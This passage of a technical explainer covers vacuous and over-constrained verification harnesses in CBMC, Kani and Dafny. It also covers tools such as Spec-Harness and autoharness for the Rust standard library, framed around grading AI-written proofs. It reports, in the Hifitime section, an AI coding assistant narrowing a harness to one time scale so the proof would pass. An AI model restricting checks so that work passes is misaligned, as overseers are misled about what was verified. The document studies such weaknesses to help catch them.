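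Of the 15 bugs that the harnesses never exposed, ten could not be exposed because CBMC ran out of memory on a machine with 188 GB. In four of these cases, this happened before the researchers had reintroduced the bug. A grader would notice these failures because CBMC would return no verdict. In the other six, CBMC ran out of memory when the researchers added a source file needed to find the bug. These cases are more dangerous because the only version of the harness that could finish missed the bug.

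Two more bugs involved `sprintf`, a C function for formatting text that CBMC doesn't support. Another needed a timer event, which CBMC doesn't support either. One was in code that had changed substantially since the original bug, and the researchers could not explain the last.

Apart from the limit on string length, none of the explained misses came from a restriction on inputs. This is good evidence for the method, but the researchers wrote the harnesses before the known bugs were reintroduced, so they never saw those bugs among the failures they had to explain. Someone who develops a harness on faulty code, as a grader does when working from an AI model's submission, sees the real bug mixed in with false alarms and may add a precondition that hides it.

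The study also offers some evidence about this harder situation. While writing the harnesses, the researchers found 19 bugs that nobody had planted: nine in RIOT, five in Zephyr and five in Contiki-NG. They evidently recognised many real failures as bugs, though the study can't show how many others they excluded with assumptions. They also knew that every function had once contained a bug, which they acknowledge may have made them more persistent.

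### How long a harness takes to write

The median harness took 72 minutes to write and 25 seconds to run. The study gives the mean writing time as 87 minutes in one place and 82 in another. For one harness, finding the right preconditions and stubs alone took four hours and 15 minutes.

These times come from people with a lot of practice. Amusuo and colleagues wrote 73 harnesses, using the first 52 to gain experience and timing only the last 21. They also left out the one-time work of getting each operating system to compile under CBMC.

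They estimate that an engineer could verify about 1,200 lines in an eight-hour day, compared with about 75 at AWS, where a new engineer took a month to verify 1,500 lines. The method may explain some of this difference, but the comparison is also between experienced researchers and a beginner.

Even at the faster rate of 72 minutes each, writing a grader's harnesses for 100 functions would take 120 hours, or three working weeks, before anyone else reviewed them. This is one reason to want a tool or an AI model to write them.

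### An overlooked coverage report at AWS

AWS publishes its harnesses for aws-c-common, a C library that many other AWS libraries depend on. Priya, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Verified Code*, converted these harnesses for use with other verification tools. They found no new bugs in the library but several in the harnesses.

One harness checks a function that swaps two elements of a priority queue. Some of its assertions sit inside an `if` statement whose condition, in simplified form, requires a to be less than b − 5 and at least b + 5. The programmer had written "and" instead of "or". No execution can meet the condition, so the assertions inside were never checked.

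This error was at least two years old. CBMC's coverage report showed that no execution reached the assertions, but apparently nobody had noticed. Priya and colleagues point out that a coverage report has no obvious threshold for passing. They found the error by checking whether each assertion was reachable, which gives a clearer result. However, their version of this check also raised false warnings when the compiler had duplicated an assertion.

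Another harness checks a function that multiplies two 64-bit numbers, a and b, and returns an error if the result is too large. To save computing time, the harness restricted a to either 0 or 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest 64-bit number. After an error, an assertion was supposed to confirm that the product was too large, but it mistakenly tested whether the sum was too large.

The restriction hid this mistake. When a is 0, the product is 0 and the function never returns an error. When a is 2⁶⁴ − 1 and b is at least 2, both the product and the sum are too large. The faulty assertion therefore holds for every permitted input, even though the harness exercises both the success and error cases.

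Removing the restriction exposes the mistake. If a and b are both 2³², their product is 2⁶⁴, one more than the largest 64-bit number, while their sum is only 2³³. Priya and colleagues got a counterexample as soon as they ran the harness without the restriction in SeaHorn, a model checker fast enough not to need it.

AWS corrected the assertion, but the new version checks none of the multiplication code that AWS ships. When AWS compiles the library for CBMC, it replaces this multiplication function with CBMC's built-in overflow test. The corrected assertion uses the same test, so the proof only compares the test with itself.

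Another of the reported errors led AWS to review all its CBMC proofs, and the review uncovered numerous further problems.

### The x86_64 error

The broadest evidence comes from Kolyakov and colleagues, who examined 2,005 harnesses in 24 projects. People largely wrote these harnesses, and the researchers found signs of AI assistance in only 5.2% of them. Many are used in daily development. According to Delmas and colleagues, three of the projects, Firecracker, s2n-quic and Hifitime, run their harnesses on every code change.

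The harnesses have a median of one precondition each, so there is usually little to review, and their median coverage is 98% of the lines they could reach. The researchers still found specification errors in 35 harnesses from ten projects.

In 24 of these, the assertion itself was wrong. For example, a harness in s2n-tls, an encryption library, tried to check that a high byte and a low byte combine to give the stored result by asserting `(hi << 8) | lo == *dest`. C evaluates `==` before `|`, so the expression compares only the low byte with the stored result, then combines the outcome with the shifted high byte. If the high byte isn't zero, the expression counts as true whatever the stored result is.

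Eight other harnesses had wrong input restrictions, and three had guards that left assertions unreachable or vacuous, much like the one in the priority queue. One wrong restriction is in x86_64, the Rust library for x86-64 processors. With clearer variable names, the two lines are:

```rust
let should_panic = addr != A || addr != B;
kani::assume(should_panic == panic_mode);
```

A and B are two different addresses. The restriction is meant to separate addresses that should cause a panic from those that should not, so that each group has its own proof. `panic_mode` is true in the panic proof and false in the other.

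| Address | `addr != A` | `addr != B` | `should_panic` | Non-panicking proof | Panic proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | false | true | true | excluded | admitted |
| B | true | false | true | excluded | admitted |
| any other | true | true | true | excluded | admitted |

An address can't equal both A and B, so at least one of the comparisons is always true, which makes `should_panic` always true. The non-panicking proof requires `should_panic` to be false, so it admits no address. Kani still reports success, for the same reason as with the contradictory harness for `put`. The panic proof admits every address, including those that should not cause a panic.

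Kolyakov and colleagues describe the panicking inputs as boundary cases, which suggests that A and B are the addresses that should cause a panic and that the programmer meant to write `==` both times. The corrected non-panicking proof would allow every address except A and B.

As with any contradictory assumption, a cover statement or a coverage report should expose this error. But Kolyakov and colleagues found it by examining the code, and they don't say whether their coverage measurements also revealed it. They measured coverage for 1,781 harnesses, of which 124 reached less than half of their lines. They classify eight of the 124 as vacuous but don't name the projects. These may not be the same eight harnesses that had wrong input restrictions, since some of those restrictions were too loose.

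The other 116 harnesses show why low coverage is an unreliable sign of vacuity. In 63, fixed inputs or configurations left some paths unexplored, which may have been deliberate. In 46, the measurement was misleading, mostly because CBMC counted placeholders for functions that the harness had intentionally left out. The last seven replaced functions with contracts, so the code below those functions never ran. A grader who investigated every harness below 50% coverage would have to look at 124 to find eight vacuous ones. A cover statement after the assumptions would avoid most of this work.

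Verification succeeded for 34 of the 35 faulty harnesses (97%) and for 97% of all 2,005 harnesses, so the verdict did not help in finding the errors.

The 35 cases are a minimum for these projects, so the share of expert harnesses that contain errors may be higher than 1.7% (35 of 2,005). While classifying the properties in the harnesses, an AI model flagged specifications that might not express what the programmer intended, and one of the researchers reviewed the flagged cases. The study doesn't measure how many errors the model overlooked. The researchers compared two AI agents, which agreed on 97% of decisions, but those decisions were about the type of property and not about whether it was correct.

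They are also a minimum for only one kind of error, a mismatch between what the programmer wrote and meant. The FreeRTOS assumption that every packet contains a whole header may have expressed what its author meant. It was wrong because real packets can be shorter, which a reviewer can't discover from the harness alone.

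## Checking assumptions through the proof and through known inputs

Comparing every assumption in a harness with every caller takes a long time, but two automatic methods can narrow the search. One examines a finished proof to see which assumptions it used, and the other checks the assumptions against inputs that a correct program accepts. The first method comes from hardware research in the 1990s.

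### Vacuity in temporal logic

Hardware engineers often verify properties about sequences of events, such as "every request is eventually followed by a grant". A system that never receives a request satisfies this property vacuously, even if it would handle a request badly. In 1997, Beer and colleagues at IBM's laboratory in Haifa warned that vacuous passes were common. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) cites their estimate that 20% of properties typically pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new design. Beer and colleagues reported that these passes always indicated a real problem in the design, the property or the environment. The environment models everything outside the circuit, including whatever sends the requests, so it serves the same purpose as the assumptions in a harness.

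Beer and colleagues could detect vacuity only in a limited class of formulas. Kupferman and Vardi (2003), in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*, extended the method to a much larger class. They also defined vacuity more broadly: a formula passes vacuously if some part of it doesn't affect whether the formula is true in the system. Their method can also produce an "interesting witness", which for the property above is an execution that satisfies it and contains a request.

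In temporal logic, the property is AG(req ⇒ AF grant), where AG means "in every reachable state" and AF means "eventually, on every path". AF grant matters if replacing it with some other formula would make the property fail. There are infinitely many possible replacements, but because AF grant occurs only once, it is enough to test false, which makes the property hardest to satisfy. The result, AG(req ⇒ false), means that no reachable state contains a request. If the model checker proves this too, the original property would have passed whatever stood in place of AF grant.

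The condition req is replaced with true instead, because that makes the formula hardest to satisfy. The result is AG(true ⇒ AF grant), which means that grants keep coming whether or not anyone requests them. If this holds, the original property passes without depending on requests.

The same test works on `(r == 0) == (n < 16)`, the assertion in the harness for `put`. The assertion combines two claims, that valid indexes return 0 and that invalid ones don't (n ≥ 16 ⇒ r ≠ 0). Replacing r ≠ 0 with false in the second claim gives n ≥ 16 ⇒ false, which means n < 16. A harness that assumes n < 16 can prove this, so its proof of the second claim was vacuous. If the harness assumes n ≠ 16 instead, the modified claim fails at n = 200, so the test finds nothing wrong.

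Trying one replacement may not be enough when a part of a property occurs more than once. Gurfinkel and Chechik give the example "if p is true now, it will remain true in the next state". In a system with a single state nothing ever changes, so the property holds whatever formula replaces both occurrences of p, and it is vacuous under Beer's definition. If an unrelated variable that alternates between true and false is added to the system, the property is no longer vacuous under that definition, because replacing p with the new variable makes the property fail. Gurfinkel and Chechik propose a definition under which adding unrelated variables doesn't change whether a property is vacuous. Checking vacuity under their definition can take a great deal of computation in general, but for properties that must hold on all executions, such as assertions, it is no harder than ordinary model checking.

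*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a system that applies a similar replacement to mathematical theorems that AI models have translated into a proof checker's language. The system replaces a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and runs the proof again. If the proof still works, the hypotheses most likely contradict each other. The developers added this check after a case involving the zeros of Fresnel integrals. The formal statement had passed as faithful in an earlier check that translated it back, but its hypotheses about the completeness and the order of the zeros could not both be true. When the new check flags a proof, the system withdraws the "verified" status, whereas Kani by default leaves its verdict unchanged when a cover statement fails.

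### Reading the proof through an unsatisfiable core

Testing every part of a program by replacement takes one run per part. A solver can provide much of the same information in a single run. When a formula has no solution, many solvers can return an unsatisfiable core, which is a subset of the formula's parts that has no solution on its own. The proof does not need anything outside the core.

For the faulty `put` and the assumption n ≠ 16, the bounds check depends on three facts:

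- the assumption, n ≠ 16
- the comparison that guards the write, n ≤ 16
- the negated goal, n ≥ 16

No number satisfies all three facts. Without the assumption, 16 would be a solution; without the comparison, 17 would be; and without the negated goal, 3 would be. The core therefore contains all three. With the contradictory assumption, n < 16 and n > 16 cannot both hold, so the core can leave out both the code and the goal.

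Tomb and co-author Anjali Joshi built this analysis into Dafny by attaching a Boolean switch to each statement. Switching off an assumption removes it, while switching off an assertion replaces it with false. The solver starts with every switch on and reports which ones are in the core. If an assertion's switch isn't among them, the proof would also have succeeded with false in place of the assertion, so the analysis gives the result of the replacement test without an extra run.

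In one Dafny example, a function `Find` has no code yet, only a contract requiring it to return an index strictly between two given positions. Another function calls `Find` on the list [42, 43] with positions 0 and 1, which have no whole number between them. Dafny then proves that the element found is 45, which isn't in the list. Each line of the contract looks sensible, and the contradiction arises only for this call. With the option `--warn-contradictory-assumptions`, Dafny warns that it proved the assertion from contradictory assumptions. Programmers who do this on purpose, in a proof by contradiction, can mark the assertion to silence the warning.

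A second option, `--warn-redundant-assumptions`, reports assumptions that no proof needed. Dafny's developers illustrate it with a binary search whose precondition requires a sorted array. The proof only has to show that the search stays inside the array, which it does even if the array is unsorted. Removing the precondition extends the proof to every array. The warning might also mean that the property is too weak, because proving that the search finds the right element would require a sorted array.

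If a proof doesn't use a line of code, that line is either unreachable or not constrained by the specification. In the same example, the specification doesn't constrain what the search returns, so someone could change its `return` statements to give any number and Dafny would still accept the program. Dafny lists unused lines in its log under "Unused by proof".

Code that a proof doesn't use can reveal an assertion that checks nothing. Certora's verifier for blockchain programs offers a similar analysis, and Certora's *Coverage Info* gives an example in which a rule calls a function that may change a fund's manager. The rule assumes that `other` and `manager` are different addresses, then asserts that the new manager differs from at least one of them. This is true of any address, much like the faulty condition in the x86_64 library. The proof uses the assertion and the assumption, so the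 assumptions aren't contradictory, but it uses nothing from the function calls. This result would show a grader that the rule had not tested the submitted code.

### How well the warnings work

Tomb and Joshi ran the analysis on two AWS cryptography libraries, Dafny's standard library and a private project. Together these had 22,792 proof goals, and Dafny issued 707 warnings. About three quarters of the warnings concerned redundant assumptions or assertions, which people could remove to simplify the programs.

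The most serious mistake was in Dafny itself. Its built-in axioms about newly created objects contradicted each other, which caused 69 warnings in one library. Reviewing that library's own assumptions would not have revealed the mistake. Most of the other contradictions were harmless, such as impossible cases in a proof, and 31 were intentional proofs by contradiction. In 17 cases, programmers had written `assume false` to skip a proof they found difficult.

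They also compared the warnings with those from smoke testing, which applies the `assert(false)` test at many points in a program. On the private project, smoke testing produced 2,897 warnings and the new analysis produced 78. Smoke testing also took longer, about 11,000 seconds compared with 8,400.

The median change in time per goal was between −4% and 6% with the analysis, but a few hard goals raised the average by 20% to 73%. Failures rose from 6 to 28 because small changes to a difficult formula can stop the solver from finding a proof. A grader should therefore take the verdict from a run without the analysis and the warnings from a second run with it, so that the analysis can't cause a correct program to fail.

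The analysis can also miss contradictions, because a formula can have several cores and solvers don't always return the smallest. In the contradictory harness for `put`, n < 16 also contradicts the negated goal, n ≥ 16. If the solver returns that pair as the core, Dafny's method finds the goal in it and doesn't warn. Reducing the core wouldn't help, since neither fact is contradictory alone. A cover statement after the assumptions doesn't have this weakness, so it remains the better test for full vacuity.

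Smaller cores help find redundant assumptions. *ProofPulse* (Silva, Martins and Mendes, 2026) applied the method to 252 AI-written Dafny programs whose preconditions people had labelled as required or optional. Its tool removes facts from the core one at a time, as long as the remaining facts still have no solution. With these reduced cores, it found a needed precondition in 63 programs, matching the human labels in every case. In six other programs, it classed a required precondition as optional. Some of these six errors may occur because Dafny loses track of conditions that begin with "for all" and always reports them as unused. A grader can check a report that an assumption is unused by deleting the assumption and repeating the proof.

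Some assumptions are reasonable even though the proof doesn't need them. In one of Silva and colleagues' examples, a function that computes a cylinder's volume requires the radius to be at least 0. The proof succeeds without that requirement because a squared radius is never negative, but a cylinder can't have a negative radius.

### Why a needed assumption can still be too strong

None of these warnings would appear for the faulty `put` with the assumption n ≠ 16, even though the assumption hides a bug. The proof uses the goal, both branches of the code and the assumption, which it needs because the code is wrong at 16. In the corrected `put`, the comparison n < 16 already prevents a bad write, so the assumption is harmless, but Dafny's method should report it as redundant.

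An unsatisfiable core shows which assumptions a proof relies on, but a caller may still violate one of them. The core also can't show whether a weaker assumption would have been enough. For example, the faulty `put` passes the bounds check when the harness assumes n < 16, and the core may contain that assumption. Assuming n ≠ 16 would also have worked, and it excludes 239 fewer inputs. Tomb and Joshi's method can split a condition at "and", "or" and "implies", but it can't split a single comparison such as n < 16.

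A list of needed assumptions is still useful to a reviewer. If a harness has ten assumptions and the proof needs two, the reviewer can delete the other eight, confirm that the proof still succeeds, and check whether callers always meet the remaining two. If a reference solution passes without an assumption that a submission needs, that assumption may be hiding a bug in the submission.

### Testing a precondition on known inputs

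*Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) tests the assumptions directly. Its method judges contracts in the Java Modeling Language (JML), which adds preconditions and postconditions to Java methods. The method needs a set of inputs and the correct output for each. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) had already used such pairs to judge postconditions, and *Spec-Harness* extended the idea to preconditions.

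The first example is an AI-written contract for `changeCase`, a method that swaps upper and lower case and returns any other character unchanged. The verifier accepts the contract despite two flaws. The precondition requires the character to lie between `A` and `z` in the character table, which excludes `+` and `~`, although the method handles both correctly. The postcondition is too weak because it allows any capital letter as the result for a lowercase one, so `changeCase` could turn `a` into `Q` without breaking the contract.

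To test a precondition, Spec-Harness replaces the method's code with a stub whose `assume` statements fix each parameter at a known value. The verifier then tries to prove that the precondition is true for those values. For a postcondition, the stub also returns the known output. Spec-Harness never runs the method while scoring.

A Kani version of this test, for the assumption n < 16 in the harness for `put`, might look like this:

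```rust
#[kani::proof]
fn admits_200() {
    let n: u8 = kani::any();
    kani::assume(n == 200);   // fix the known input
    assert!(n < 16);          // the assumption is now a goal
}
```

The original harness discarded the input 200. This test asserts the same condition instead of assuming it, so it fails on 200. Contradictory preconditions make the test fail on every input.

A failed proof doesn't always mean that the precondition is false, because OpenJML, the verifier that Misu and colleagues use, may run out of time. For every check, Spec-Harness therefore tries to prove both the condition and its negation. If the first proof succeeds, the precondition admits the input, and if the second succeeds, the precondition rejects it. When neither proof finishes within 300 seconds, the check doesn't count towards the score.

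The two runs also protect against contradictory contracts in helper methods. A precondition may call a helper method, whose contract the verifier assumes is true. If that contract required a result to be both above and below 0, the verifier could prove the precondition both true and false for 200. With only the first run, Spec-Harness would record that the precondition admits 200. When helper contracts are present, Spec-Harness counts a check only if exactly one of the two proofs succeeds.

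Spec-Harness scores the precondition and the postcondition separately, so a low score shows which one to repair. For the precondition, it measures the share of valid inputs admitted, which falls if the precondition is too strong, and the share of invalid inputs rejected, which falls if it is too weak. Valid inputs alone can't reveal a precondition that is too weak. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), 106 of 110 AI-written Dafny contracts were logically equivalent to experts' versions, and three of the remaining four had preconditions that were too weak. After the researchers added tests that should fail, the AI model corrected all four.

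### Preconditions that reject valid inputs

Misu and colleagues applied Spec-Harness to 14,934 contracts that had passed the verifier. AI models wrote most of them, but the worst preconditions came from an older tool called Houdini, which generates conditions from templates and deletes those that the verifier disproves. This removes postconditions that the code breaks, but the verifier can't disprove preconditions because it assumes they are true. Houdini therefore keeps all of its candidate preconditions, even if they contradict each other.

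Houdini had the highest success rate of any approach in the study, with verified contracts for 94.2% of the methods in one benchmark and 66.9% in another. Among the verified contracts that had a postcondition, 90.7% had preconditions that rejected every valid input in the test. A grader that counted only verified results would rank Houdini first, even though most of its verified contracts are vacuous.

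Houdini did much better on rejecting invalid inputs, because a precondition that rejects every input also rejects the invalid ones. It rejected at least three quarters of the invalid inputs for 49% of the relevant methods in the first benchmark and 43% in the second. A grader that rewarded harnesses only for preventing false alarms would also reward assumptions that exclude every input.

AI coding agents had a smaller version of the problem. On the first benchmark, OpenAI's Codex wrote contracts that verified for 88% of the methods, but only 72% of the methods had a verified contract that also accepted at least three quarters of the valid inputs. When Codex could see its Spec-Harness scores while working, the 72% rose to 84%, while the share that verified stayed at 88%. Its instructions had asked it to improve only the postcondition scores.

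Scores did not always help. On the second benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Code produced fewer verified contracts when it was given them, and the share of methods whose contract met the precondition target fell from 49% to 38%. Given scores, it often wrote stronger postconditions that were harder to prove within its limit of ten tool calls.

Many of the preconditions may have been unnecessary. Two doctoral students examined 350 methods from the benchmarks and judged that 70% needed no explicit precondition. They also rated preconditions in 100 contracts without seeing the Spec-Harness scores, and their ratings agreed fairly well with those scores (κ = 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

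### Both methods on the four harnesses

The table compares the two methods on the faulty `put`. The known inputs are 3, 200 and 16. A correct version returns 0 for 3 and −1 for 200 and 16.

| Assumption | What the proof shows | 3 | 200 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | no proof to examine | admitted | admitted | admitted |
| n < 16 | `return -1` unused | admitted | rejected | rejected |
| n < 16 and n > 16 | goal unused, if the solver returns that core | rejected | rejected | rejected |
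| n ≠ 16 | no warning | admitted | admitted | rejected |

One ordinary valid input is enough to reveal the contradictory harness, and one invalid index is enough to reveal the harness that assumes n < 16. In both cases the proof also gives a hint, without anyone supplying an example. The proof gives no hint when the harness assumes n ≠ 16, and the known-input test catches that assumption only if 16 is among the inputs. Five inputs chosen at random from the 256 would include 16 about 2% of the time.

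Misu and colleagues use only five known pairs per method when scoring. They choose them from candidates supplied by a test generator, the extreme values of each parameter, and a search that makes small changes to a correct program. The search keeps an input if a changed version gives a different result from the correct program and no earlier input had exposed that version. For example, if `n < 16` in a correct `put` is changed to `n <= 16`, only the input 16 separates the two versions, so the search would keep 16 as soon as it tried it. On the two benchmarks, the five chosen pairs reached about 98% of the branches and exposed 89% of the changed versions.

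This procedure needs the correct program because Misu and colleagues also use it to decide which inputs are valid. An input is valid if the program returns normally and invalid if it crashes. Suppose a grader had no correct version and ran a Java translation of the faulty `put` instead. The translation would crash at 16, so the grader would label 16 invalid and give the harness that assumes n ≠ 16 full marks for excluding it.

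Asking an AI model to write the examples doesn't remove the problem if the same model also writes the contract. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) describes a system called LeetProof, which has a model write both and checks them against each other. Either one could be wrong when a check fails, and no check fails if both make the same wrong assumption, such as that callers never send 16.

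A grader without a reference solution can still collect inputs from the program's real callers. If one of those inputs violates a precondition, the precondition is too strong, and the grader doesn't need to know the correct output to show this. One truncated packet recorded from a network would have been enough to reject the FreeRTOS assumption that every packet contains a whole header.

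## Harnesses generated by a tool for the Rust standard library

Another way to avoid over-constrained harnesses is to generate them without assumptions. Engineers at AWS have generated such harnesses for thousands of functions in Rust's standard library, the basic code for numbers, text and collections that comes with the language.

### A contest to verify the library

The Rust Foundation and AWS launched a campaign to verify the Rust standard library in November 2024. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library*, by Cook, Delmas and colleagues, reports that the library has about 34,000 functions, roughly 7,500 of them "unsafe". Rust's compiler normally rules out most memory errors, but an unsafe function relies on its callers to meet conditions that the compiler can't check. Programmers usually state these conditions in a comment. Another 3,000 functions are safe to call but use unsafe code internally.

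The campaign mainly aims to prove that functions never cause undefined behaviour, such as reading outside an array. Once undefined behaviour occurs, the language guarantees nothing. Most of the proofs don't show that a function returns the right result.

The organisers divide the work into challenges, each with a list of functions, permitted assumptions and success criteria. At the time of Le Blanc and Lam's 2025 review, *Lessons Learned So Far From Verifying the Rust Standard Library (work-in-progress)*, rewards ranged from $5,000 to $25,000.

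At first, contributors wrote nearly everything by hand. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* (2026) reports a total of 725 Kani harnesses for the first year, 694 of them backed by function contracts. Cook and colleagues give the same figures for the first fifteen months.

Growth in hand-written contracts levelled off around October 2025. At about that time, `core`, one of the library's three parts, had 9,078 functions that were unsafe or contained unsafe code. Le Blanc and Lam found contracts on 361 of them (4%), and they point out that a function with a contract has not necessarily been verified.

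### How autoharness builds a proof

AWS's Kani team responded with autoharness, a Kani command that writes harnesses and runs them. It works on the compiler's internal version of a program, so the source code doesn't change. The command lists every function and keeps those whose arguments it can generate. It then calls each remaining function with a nondeterministic value for every argument, and Kani runs its automatic checks on all the code the call can reach.

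For the Rust version of `put`, the body of the generated harness would be:

```rust
let n: u8 = kani::any();
put(n);
```

Since `n` can take all 256 values, Kani reports the bad write at 16. Kani's *Automatic Harness Generation* demonstrates the command on the tutorial function that crashes only when its input is 1023, and the command finds the crash without help from the programmer.

The generated harness has no assertion about the result, however. If `put` returned 0 for an invalid index, this harness would not notice.

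Each type has its own code for producing nondeterministic values, which Kani calls its `Arbitrary` implementation. For a structure, the code generates each field separately. For an enum, a type with several alternative forms, it chooses any form and fills in that form's fields. Kani's manual describes an earlier version of autoharness that skipped a structure or enum if nobody had supplied this code. The version that Cook and colleagues describe can write the code itself. If one form of an enum contains something this version can't generate, it skips the whole function rather than leaving out only that form, which would restrict the inputs without any warning.

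If a function has a contract, autoharness generates a contract harness instead, so the precondition restricts the inputs.

### Functions that autoharness skips

Autoharness skipped 17,207 functions. More than half of these, 9,635, are generic, meaning they work with many types. Rust compiles a separate copy of a generic function for each type that a program uses it with, and autoharness can't choose the types. A generic function may still be checked indirectly if, for example, an eligible function calls it with 8-bit integers, in which case Kani checks that copy.

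Another 3,826 skipped functions take an argument that Kani can't generate, such as a raw pointer or reference. A pointer must point to suitable memory, and a growable list has no maximum length. A further 3,246 belong to Kani itself.

These gaps affect some of the library's most widely used code. Cook and colleagues list strings, vectors and iterators among the parts the campaign has covered only partially or not at all.

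### How harness counts relate to function counts

The table shows the results for March 2026. "Safe with unsafe code" means functions that are safe to call but use unsafe code internally.

| Kind of function | Hand-written harnesses | Generated harnesses | Generated and verified | Verified with a contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 675 | 4,645 | 806 | 184 |
| Safe with unsafe code | 12 | 1,126 | 970 | 44 |
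| Other safe functions | 38 | 10,977 | 10,194 | 67 |
| All | 725 | 16,748 | 11,970 | 295 |

Autoharness writes one harness per eligible function, so its 16,748 harnesses are for 16,748 different functions. Together with the 17,207 functions it skipped, these make up the 33,955 functions in the version of the library that Cook and colleagues counted. Writing this many harnesses by hand would take about 20,000 hours at 72 minutes each, the median time for the experienced researchers who wrote C harnesses.

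Delmas and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that Kani verifies over 16,000 of the library's harnesses on every code change, in about 69 minutes. That is the number of harnesses Kani runs, and 29% of them did not pass in the March results. According to the listing for a September talk at RustConf (2026), more than 11,000 functions have been proved free of key memory-safety violations, which fits the 11,970 that passed. Excluding Kani's own functions, that is about 39% of the library.

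A single function may need more than a dozen hand-written harnesses. One challenge requires contributors to verify pointer functions for every integer type and several other kinds of type, and a contract harness can check a generic function for only one type, according to Kani's design document *Function Contracts*.

This casts doubt on one of the campaign's totals. Cook and colleagues add the 694 hand-written contract harnesses to the 295 functions that autoharness verified with a contract, and report 989 functions verified against contracts. Their graph shows only 492 functions with hand-written contracts in two of the library's three parts. They probably counted some functions more than once, because several harnesses can check one function and autoharness can verify a contract that already has a hand-written harness.

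### Which errors this prevents

Of the 11,970 verified functions, 11,675 have no contract. If such a function takes only integers, its harness adds no assumptions, so A drops out of the formula and leaves E ∧ ¬P. The harness therefore can't have contradictory assumptions or exclude the value 16.

An example from Le Blanc and Lam shows how much difference this can make, although they use it only to introduce harnesses. The function doubles a 32-bit integer and returns nothing if the input is too large:

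```rust
fn double(x: i32) -> Option<i32> {
    if x > i32::MAX / 2 { None } else { Some(x * 2) }
}
```

One harness is meant to check that `double` doesn't overflow and that it returns `None` for large inputs. It assumes that the input is greater than `i32::MAX / 2` and asserts that the result is `None`. The proof succeeds, but the assumption excludes every input that reaches the multiplication, the only operation that could overflow. The function does overflow for very negative inputs. For example, doubling −1,073,741,825 gives −2,147,483,650, which is 2 below the smallest signed 32-bit integer.

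Autoharness would call `double` with every 32-bit integer, and Kani's automatic overflow check would fail. But if someone changed `None` to `Some(0)`, only the hand-written harness would detect the change.

### Restrictions in types, size limits and contracts

A generated harness can still contain restrictions that come from the code for a type. For example, Kani's *Arbitrary Trait* shows that the code generating values of `NonZeroU8`, Rust's type for nonzero 8-bit integers, picks any 8-bit integer and then assumes it isn't zero. This assumption is harmless because it excludes no valid `NonZeroU8` value.

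Programmers can also write this code for their own types, and then nothing guarantees that the restriction is right. Suppose `put` took an `Index` type whose generator assumed a value below 16. Every harness with an `Index` argument would inherit the restriction, and a contradictory assumption in the generator would make all their proofs vacuous. A grader who runs autoharness should check whether the submission defines its own generators.

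Size limits also restrict these harnesses, as they do hand-written ones. Kani's *Bounded Non-deterministic variables* describes a way to generate growable lists up to a length the programmer chooses.

Even when inputs have a fixed size, programmers may limit their values to save time. A 2024 blog post by Kani's developers, *Function Contracts*, verifies a contract for a greatest-common-divisor function. The harness assumes that both 64-bit inputs are at most 255, because checking the full range took too long. The developers then use the contract in place of the function when they verify code from Firecracker, which calls the function with much larger numbers. The proof of the Firecracker code therefore relies on a contract that nobody has verified for those numbers.

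The developers acknowledge this and recommend putting the limit in the contract's precondition instead. Kani would then check the limit wherever the contract replaced the function, and the Firecracker proof would fail. Kani does not make this check when the limit is in an assume statement in the contract's harness.

Autoharness would not add the limit of 255, but its proofs can take too long for the same reason. In Hifitime, a library for handling dates and times, 57 of 158 automatically generated harnesses exceeded a 60-second limit, according to Delmas and colleagues. Each harness rechecked the same loop, in a function that many others call. The researchers replaced that function with a verified contract, and a typical caller's proof, which had timed out at 90 seconds, then finished in under a second.

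Another harness for Hifitime, written by an AI coding assistant, also timed out. It accepted any point in time on any of the library's time scales, and one of those scales uses a sine function, which made the formula too hard to solve. The assistant restricted the harness to a different scale. The new proof finished, but it covers only that scale.

Contracts are the most direct way to restrict a generated harness. If the Rust version of `put` had the precondition n < 16, autoharness would produce the same restricted proof as the hand-written harness with that assumption. A contradictory precondition would make the proof vacuous. For any function with a contract, the command prints that it is checking the contract "against all possible inputs", even though the precondition may exclude some or all of them.

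Verifying a caller with the contract in place of `put` may expose a precondition that is too strong, because the proof fails if the caller can pass 16. If the precondition is contradictory, every reachable call would fail. But autoharness doesn't automatically replace functions with their contracts, so a function's own proof can pass while its precondition remains untested.

### False alarms on unsafe functions

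Like other harnesses without assumptions, the generated ones can cause false alarms. Suppose an unsafe version of `put` writes to the array without checking `n`, and the requirement that `n` be below 16 is documented in a comment. Autoharness can't use the comment, so it tries all 256 values of `n`, and Kani reports a failure that no correct caller would cause.

Structs can cause the same problem. Rust's `Duration` type stores part of a time span in nanoseconds, and safe code may rely on that part being less than a billion. The compiler doesn't enforce such rules, so a generator that fills in each field separately may break them. The campaign added a way to state a type's rules in code, but autoharness applies a rule only if the function's contract includes it.

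The results suggest that missing preconditions are a serious problem. Only 17% of the harnesses for unsafe functions passed, compared with 93% of those for ordinary safe functions. Unsafe functions account for 28% of the generated harnesses but 80% of those that didn't pass. Some of these failures aren't false alarms, because the proof ran out of time or reached an operation that Kani can't model. Cook and colleagues use the label "needs contract" for failures on inputs that no well-behaved caller would construct, but they don't report how many there were.

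Adding a precondition is the right response to a false alarm, but it again risks excluding a real input. Some conditions are also hard to write as preconditions. For example, `Rc::from_raw` requires a pointer produced by a particular other function, so the condition depends on the pointer's history.

The researchers have also tried using AI models to turn safety comments into contracts. They have not yet measured how accurate these contracts are, and a person must review each one before it is added to the library.

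A pass can also be hard to interpret. For 622 unsafe functions, the proof succeeded on all inputs without a precondition, even though the functions are marked as needing one. Some may be harmless as far as Kani's checks go, and others may be dangerous in ways Kani doesn't check, such as breaking Rust's rules about which pointers may refer to the same memory. Cook and colleagues say that telling these cases apart requires human review or another kind of analysis. These proofs cover every input, but P may leave out the property that matters.

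### How the campaign reviews contracts

The contest's rules, published as Verify Rust Standard Library, require at least two committee members to approve each contribution. Reviewers compare its contracts and harnesses with the safety conditions in the library's documentation. Contributors may add conditions about correct results, as long as these don't interfere with the safety proof, for instance by over-constraining the inputs. One challenge also requires contributors to list the assumptions behind each proof and explain how others can audit it.

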